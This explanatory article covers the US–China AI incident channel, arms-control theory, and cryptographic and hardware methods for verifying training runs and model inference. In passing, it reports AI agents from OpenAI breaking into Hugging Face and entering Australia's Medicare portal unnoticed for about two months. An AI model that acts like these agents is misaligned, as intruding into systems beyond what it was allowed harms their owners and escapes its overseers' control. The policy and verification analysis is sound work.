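Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Most of the replies Mowshowitz collected from AI safety researchers were also favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on, and hoped other companies would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

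Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, which doesn't reflect algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for over two decades, stressed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

Mowshowitz reports only Microsoft following OpenAI's example. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its new base model, MAI-2, which Suleyman placed in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had already been fairly open about how it built the model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. Someone who knows both a model's score and the computing used to train it can begin to estimate how efficient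 the developer's methods are, which OpenAI's chart alone does not allow.

Microsoft is an unusual rival, however, because, as Exame notes, it owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and has a licence to its technology until 2032. Microsoft has less to fear from OpenAI knowing its position than Anthropic or Google would. A single score also does not show how fast Microsoft is improving. Microsoft's reply shows that two companies can make comparable measurements when they already cooperate.

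Anthropic faces more pressure to respond, because METR's public report on the company's pace left out much of the underlying evidence. Calvin suspects that the unredacted report contains equivalent scores, though he says he has no inside knowledge. He argues that Anthropic should publish them whether or not it thinks perplexity is a good basis for limits.

Securities law may partly explain Anthropic's silence. Mowshowitz points out that the company is in a quiet period after its share offering, which restricts what it can say until 14 December. If it published the figure, investors could also ask why such an important number was missing from its prospectus, and could challenge every choice behind the calculation. Securities law made Anthropic more candid in its prospectus, but it now gives the company a reason to withhold a figure that would help outsiders measure its acceleration. Once the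 quiet period ends, Anthropic will find it harder to withhold the figure without explaining why.

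## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

A limit agreed only among American developers would not bind Chinese developers, so its value depends partly on what the two governments can believe about each other. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. Two years later, during President Trump's visit to China, the governments agreed to resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

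Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue, which is part of the existing trade consultations. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that they met in New York on 20 September and discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The dialogue had held its first session by the time the presidents met in Washington later that week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

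### One agreement, two names

Each government published its own account of the Washington summit. The table compares the Chinese text, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
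| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept saying "AI". The difference in terms would matter if one side thought the channel covered only very advanced systems, since a fairly simple agent could shut down a power station. American officials seem to use the new term for all AI, so the risk is probably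 small.

A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident or names the people who will answer. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. It is also unclear how the channel fits with the armed forces, which are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication. A treasury official might see foreign agents in a power grid as an accident while a general sees an attack. Either side might also decline to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

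### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". In September he suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

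Sharing test methods is a sensible place to start, because both governments want to know whether a model would help terrorists, and neither has to reveal how it trains its own models. But each side could learn how the other tests for a dangerous ability without learning what the other intends to do if it finds one.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, he also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker. If a general orders an offensive and drones then choose their own targets, a human was involved in launching the operation but not in every decision.

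Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike, so for now the promise gives little evidence that either side will keep it. Public accounts of the summit also left open what counts as an incident and who responds on the channel.

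### What a message can prove

The channel could still be useful in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagines AI agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose that agents from an American company enter the control system of a Chinese port. A prompt message from Washington could tell Beijing which company was responsible and whom to contact, and could win some time before anyone retaliates. But a government that had ordered the attack would probably send the same message. Beijing needs some further reason to believe it, and several things could supply one:

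- Washington could report the intrusion before China notices it. A spy would rarely give away an operation that was still working.
- It could announce when the agents will stop, so that Chinese engineers can watch their own network and see whether they do.
- It could hand over logs of the agents' task and commands, which China can compare with the traces on its machines.
- It could help with repairs by listing the flaws the agents used, the passwords they took and any hidden access they left behind.
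- It could show that the same agents had also attacked American targets, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose that Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The United States would always send the message after an accident, and 90% of the time after an attack. The message alone raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that Washington also gives full help with repairs. It would do this after 60% of accidents, since it might sometimes want to protect secrets, but an attacker that had sent the message would do it only 5% of the time, because it would lose its way back in. The chance of an accident is then

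(0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.3225 ≈ 93%

A halt is less convincing if the other side may have been spying, because it may already have copied the port's files. An attacker that wanted to disable the port gives up the chance to do so when it stops.

Logs have a different weakness. China can check the commands that reached its own machines, but the evidence of intention is in the company's instructions to its agents, which a dishonest company could rewrite. Sharing the full logs would also reveal how the company's agents and monitoring work. An outside assessor could confirm that the logs were genuine, as METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. But Beijing might not trust an American assessor, and Washington would probably trust a Chinese one even less.

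The channel could also give attackers an excuse. If each side forgives whatever the other calls an accident, a government can attack and blame a rogue agent. The two governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing that the country an attack came from pays for the damage, whether or not it intended the attack.

To send a prompt message, the government also has to know what happened. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to discover that its model had entered Australia's Medicare portal. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington might have denied responsibility in good faith and then had to admit that it was wrong. It would do better to say that it does not know yet and is checking than to confidently deny responsibility.

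### Why the agreement is so modest

Two rivals that both build up their weapons often end up no safer and much poorer, so an agreement to build fewer should benefit both. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom make such agreements because each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons to detect cheating, but seeing that much may make the other side easier to attack.

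In simplified form, let *d* be the least transparency that would reveal cheating in time to respond, and *v* the most that a state can allow without becoming dangerously vulnerable. An agreement is possible only if, for both states,

*d* ≤ *v*

Suppose inspectors need to see 60% of a country's missile sites to detect cheating, but a rival that knew the locations of more than 40% could destroy the country's forces in a surprise attack. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides, even if both wanted to disarm.

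Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq feared that weapons inspections would help the United States attack it, and in December 1998 American and British forces did bomb sites that inspectors had visited. The theory also fits cases where rivals reached an agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count without inspectors on the ground.

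A limit on training powerful models looks more like the Iraqi case. Satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a new model or serving customers, so *d* is high. Both sides also have a low *v*. American records would help Chinese developers copy American methods. Trump, who puts the American lead at between one and two years, said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An inventory of China's chips would show Washington which ones had evaded its export controls and where to tighten them.

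The model fits AI less well in other ways. Coe and Vaynman are mainly concerned with exposure to attack, but with AI the greater danger may be that a rival copies what it sees. That danger outlasts the agreement, because a country can move its missiles after leaving a missile treaty but cannot make a rival forget a training method. Private companies also own most of the systems, so each government would have to monitor its own industry before it could honestly report to the other.

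Some AI capabilities are unusually easy to check. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so in 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models without needing China's permission. Washington can learn a lot about released models this way, but nothing about those that Chinese companies keep to themselves.

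The incident channel is feasible because a government only has to explain one event after it has happened, and can choose what evidence to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". To work, such a treaty would require a way to lower *d*, which is the purpose of technical methods for checking training runs.

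### Giving up biological weapons in 1969

A country could also stop by itself and hope that its rival notices. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The army destroyed its stockpile, and the government turned part of Fort Detrick, the main research centre, into a cancer laboratory. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

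The US renunciation of biological weapons was public, expensive and real. The Soviet Union still expanded its own programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas heard similar accounts from former participants they interviewed for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

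This is good evidence of what people inside the programme believed, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, believed. Its members may have doubted Nixon too, or they may have believed him and seen a chance to get ahead. Soviet biologists were also promising the military new weapons based on genetic engineering, so the programme had support at home regardless of what the Americans did.

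The United States may also have undermined its own signal. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he is right, the FBI was encouraging the Soviet Union to disbelieve a true statement by another part of the US government.

Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, 22 years after the American programme ended, when he toured former weapons sites and saw that they could not be hiding one. By his account, the inspection did not convince his superiors in Moscow, who had reasons not to be convinced and still wanted the delegation to report a hidden programme.

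An American pause in AI training would be harder to believe than Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons. A dismantled weapons plant looks different from a working one, but a data centre that has stopped training models can look the same from outside as one that hasn't, and it can resume training within hours. If the United States wanted China to match a pause, it would have to arrange some form of inspection from the start.

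### Mixed signals

China also has to decide which American statements to believe. In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Before the summit, he said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate regulation, but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". It adds that the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

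A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Trump will accept rules that place little burden on the United States and reject any that threaten its lead. The 2025 American AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", supports this reading.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence of what Washington wants than a friendly summit. But US policy has not been consistent. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* points out that Trump had earlier weakened such policies and allowed sales of more advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. China threatened countermeasures over the November controls while calling the summit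 "positive and constructive", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Chinese statements are more consistent but hard to interpret. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi calls for rules that apply worldwide and for AI to stay under human control. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Yet China's 2017 national plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. A country that is behind has reason to support limits and sharing whether or not it cares about safety, so China's support for them is weak evidence of what it would do if it took the lead.

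Bessent's comments could make the channel less effective. He wrongly told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal. If American officials believe him, they will be too suspicious of Chinese messages. In the earlier calculation, a government that initially put the chance of an accident at 20% would raise it to only 77% after the same message and help with repairs.

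### What each side can learn about the other's companies

American companies argue about their plans in public, but the Chinese government has to work out whose statements matter. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promises to pace the company's training while the US president promises not to slow down, and both could be sincere.

Washington has less public debate to follow in China, but Chinese companies do have to disclose information to their own government. Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to file information about any algorithm that could influence public opinion, including its type, its uses and the company's own assessment of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, publishes part of each filing.

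Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithms work, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The Chinese government has more power over public releases than the US government does, because American developers can refuse to let their government test a model first.

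The 2024 guidance behind the assessment called for companies to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions. It covered 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to content that threatens state power. Most of these risks concern what a chatbot might say, but a model that gives politically acceptable answers can still be very good at breaking into computers.

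Foreigners learn much less from these rules than Chinese officials do, because the public lists mainly show which services exist and who runs them. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A large training run or an agent used only inside a laboratory could fall outside them, just as some American and European rules do not cover internal models.

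Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour if they affect critical infrastructure. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. But the Chinese rule mainly concerns harm to an operator's own systems, so it may not cover a company whose AI agents break into another company's systems.

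Both governments could close that gap without a treaty or any exchange of secrets. Each could require its developers to report within hours when their agents enter a foreign system, including during training and internal tests, and could tell the other government that it has this rule. The official who answers the channel would then be more likely to know about an incident before the other country calls.

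## Technical proposals for checking a training run without exposing secrets

Reporting rules would help each government learn more about its own companies, but would not let either government prove to the other that a company had kept within an agreed limit on training. Suppose a developer announces that its next training run will use no more than 10²⁶ operations and no data on dangerous pathogens. The company's complete records could prove both claims, but would also reveal its methods.

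Computer scientists are looking for ways to check a developer's claims about a training run while its model and data stay secret. If they succeed, states could detect each other's cheating without revealing too much about themselves. Coe and Vaynman found that this is rarely possible in arms control.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an unusually complete early design. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can supply reactors or bombs, so inspectors have to find out how a country is using them. Likewise, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. His scheme is meant for a developer that would break the rules, but only if it expected to get away with it.

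### Fingerprints on the chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights across many. In Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each chip pauses the work at random moments, copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory and computes a cryptographic hash of the copy. The developer keeps the copy in its own storage, and only the hash goes into a log for the inspector.

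A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to build another file with the same string. A developer could therefore publish the hash of its training plan today, keep the plan secret for a year and then release it. Anyone could recompute the hash and see whether the developer had altered the plan. (A very short plan would need some random text added, or outsiders could try likely versions until one matched.)

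The pauses have to be random because a developer that knew when the next one was coming could briefly load a harmless model. They also have to be infrequent, since thousands of other chips may have to wait while one makes its copy. In Shavit's examples, each chip logs a hash about once every ten days.

To prevent a dishonest developer from replacing the logging software, the chips would run only software that carries the chipmaker's digital signature. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Government hackers with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat this protection, but most such attacks physically damage the chip, and an inspector could look for the damage afterwards.

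### The record of the run

An inspector can learn nothing from a hash alone, so the developer must also keep what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (full copies of the model saved at intervals). When the inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of a training run that would have led to the weights that were hashed.

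Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats only some short segments. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains the model on the data recorded for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small hardware effects make each run slightly different, so the inspector accepts any result within a small distance of the saved checkpoint. Shavit took this method from earlier work on "proof of learning", which was designed to help developers prove that they owned a model.

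To protect the developer's secrets, the inspector would check the training run on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer initially hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the chosen segments. The software then tests whether the run obeyed the rule, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. The rule could limit total computing power, ban certain data or set a maximum score on a benchmark.

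Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on a human assessor, but engineers from both countries could take apart the same cluster of machines before trusting it to check a training run. The cluster would still need hardware that can reproduce the developer's training, which may be hard to get if the developer uses unusual chips.

The biggest unsolved problem is that a developer could submit a convincing fake transcript of its training run. Researchers have already built false transcripts that passed early versions of proof of learning. Shavit's version has to withstand a state willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost. Requiring the developer to commit to its data and settings before training would help, because it cannot know then which weights the chips will log. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)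 does. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to future work.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that 1% of the segments in a transcript are false and an inspector picks 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how long the run was. If the transcript has 30,000 segments of equal length, checking 300 of them repeats 1% of the original computation. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead.

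The table shows how changes in the assumptions affect the result.

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks catch the developer |
|---|---|
| 1% of segments are false, and every check is reliable | 95% |
| Each check misses half of the false segments it examines | 78% |
| The developer can redraw the sample in private up to 20 times | 37% |
| Only 0.01% of segments are false | 3% |
| The developer knows in advance which segments the inspector will pick | 0% |
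| The forbidden training took place on undeclared chips | 0% |

Falsifying 0.01% of segments would not matter for a limit on total computing power, but it might be enough to hide some dangerous training data. If software picks the sample on the developer's own machines, the developer can privately rerun the selection until it gets a sample it likes.

Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest developers. If hardware differences make one in 1,000 honest segments fail the comparison, an honest developer has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Inspectors would need to repeat a failed check before drawing any conclusion.

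Shavit uses similar arithmetic to decide how many chips to inspect. Suppose that a company owns 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, and secretly devotes 314 of them to a forbidden run for a year. At full speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Over a month, a chip that logs a hash every ten days on average has a 95% chance of logging at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a chance of 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.00298, of exposing the run. For a 90% chance of catching it during the year, the inspector must examine

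ln(1 − 0.90) / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 chips

The number falls quickly as the forbidden run gets larger:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, if the company owns 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, because weights logged before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a breach. Inspectors who want to catch smaller breaches can set their own threshold at half the legal limit.

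Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detection would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world may well have more chips now, but the largest runs have grown too, and the number of inspections depends on the ratio of chips to run size.

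### Keeping track of the chips

Random sampling works only if the inspector has a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes an international register that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so counting the chips as they leave is feasible. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would check serial numbers to make sure no company had secretly passed on its chips.

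By 2023, however, chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them. The scheme cannot detect a run small enough to fit on these chips.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and inspectors cannot yet reliably distinguish it from training. Until they can, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The inspector could then vouch only for the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run would use the exempt ones.

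### Checking the training data

A rule may cover the data a model was trained on as well as the amount of computing used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a developer can convince an inspector that it has declared its real training data.

Their main test relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a piece of data *d*, they define memorisation as

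average loss on text the model has never seen − loss on *d*

where loss is the kind of prediction error that OpenAI published as log-perplexity. If the developer says that it trained on a batch of articles between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, memorisation of those articles should jump at the sixth. If there is no jump, the developer probably used other data or invented the checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues also make it harder to find a false dataset that fits the finished model. The developer hashes all its data and uses the result to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing even one bit of the data would change the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

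Experiments with these tests used GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and three models from the Pythia family, the largest with a billion. In one simulated fraud, the developer joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. In another, the developer invented intermediate checkpoints to smooth out such a jump, but the memorisation test detected them.

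Undeclared extra data was harder to catch. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the memorisation test missed it, because an inspector cannot test for data that the developer has not declared. Repeating the segment revealed the addition. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape detection, since the inspector may not repeat those segments.

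Not counting any repeated segments, the new tests use only 1.3% as much computation as the original training if the inspector examines 1% of the data. The method requires the inspector to see the data and the weights, though Choi and colleagues suggest using a trusted cluster to limit this exposure. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training and the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. This is a serious gap in 2026, when developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

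### Proving which model gave an answer

A developer might release a different model from the one an assessor approved. Proofs of inference address this by showing that a particular model produced a particular output.

Some proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, similar to a hash. With each answer the model gives, the developer can then supply a proof that running the agreed calculation on the question with those weights produces that answer. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights.

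At the start of November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these measurements:

- The developer spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers roughly 16 million requests.
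- One H100 can produce proofs for about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

Earlier systems were far slower. Anthropic reports that one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, the same 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

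Proving an answer takes 72 times as much computing as producing it, so proving every answer is impractical, but inspectors could again use a sample. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of revealing it, and inspectors could check them in about an hour and a half. Proving one answer in 1,000 would increase the provider's computing by roughly 7%.

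FlashProve cannot yet do this for an ordinary commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and it proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Commercial services normally use less exact arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers fully matched those from the whole-number version. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which some developers treat as a secret.

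Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking random paths through the model's calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, proposes checking random parts of the calculation that a commercial service actually performs. At the default settings, a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass every time. Song argues that common frauds, such as substituting a smaller model, would make nearly all of it wrong. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

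Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead. The chip keeps data encrypted and signs a report of which software it is running. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that such hardware is available now, but that the H100's stated protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Those protections may satisfy a customer worried about remote hackers, but they are much less reassuring when the suspected cheat has physical access to the chips. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

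PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". For example, suppose a developer says it has paused training and is using a data centre only to serve customers. A verifier could check proofs for a random sample of answers to confirm which model was running, then use the total number of answers to calculate how much computing they required. If serving customers explained only 60% of the site's activity, the developer would have to account for the rest.

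### What works now and what needs new hardware

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas into six layers of verification. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, is a co-author.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
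| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work and compare the total with measurements | Existing data centres could use them, after more research and the construction of trusted clusters |
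| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden activity | Already familiar to states, but hard for others to check |

Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, and several together are stronger. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The gain disappears if all three share a weakness, such as a supplier that secretly works for one side.

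Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they are too loyal or frightened to disclose it. An engineer who exposed a secret government project could face worse than losing their job.

Developers could also start now to give an independent body cryptographic commitments to every checkpoint and the data used to produce it, as the working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes. The commitments would reveal neither the checkpoints nor the data. They would cost little and make it much harder for a developer to change its account of a run later, but they would not show that it had declared every run.

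Baker and colleagues expect people to find ways around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps and sensors could probably be ready sooner than new chips because they can be added to existing data centres, but engineers still have to build them and let hostile experts try to break them.

New chips also take time to replace old ones. Suppose designers need three years to add secure logging to the leading chips, and the world's stock of chips then doubles every year. Three years after the design work is finished, chips without secure logging would still make up an eighth of the total. On these assumptions, a state that wanted the new chips to dominate by the early 2030s would have to begin almost immediately.

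### Signs visible from outside

A government can look for data centres from space without permission. Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and new connections to the electricity grid. A site with 100,000 busy chips would be hard to hide because it would use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. This assumes each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

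A smaller site could still break an important rule. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, above the threshold in Biden's order or SB 53. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would need about 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, which an ordinary-looking industrial building could supply. A developer could also spread the work across several sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers.

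Power meters inside a known site are more precise. If a company declares work for 70,000 chips, which should use about 98 megawatts, and the meter reads 140, the company has to explain the other 42 or so. A low reading is easier to interpret than a high one, because a data centre that uses almost no power cannot be training a large model. Switching a site off would therefore convincingly show that training there had stopped, but few developers could switch off the computers that serve their customers.

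### From a clean record to the next decision

All these methods check a developer's conduct and resources. Suppose that a developer promises to stop a run at 10²⁶ operations and has used 9 × 10²⁵. Its hashes, transcript and power readings may show that it has followed its plan so far, but they cannot show whether it will stop when it reaches the limit next week, because its managers may not have decided yet.

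If the developer does continue, its rivals can find out through inspections, but they may find out late. The 771 inspections in the earlier example had a 90% chance of exposing the forbidden run over a year. Spread evenly, they would have only about a 17% chance of exposing it in the first month. For a 90% chance every month, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a month, or more than 9,000 a year. A rival that needed three months to restart its own training might consider that worth paying for, because it could then pause without having to trust the other side's intentions.
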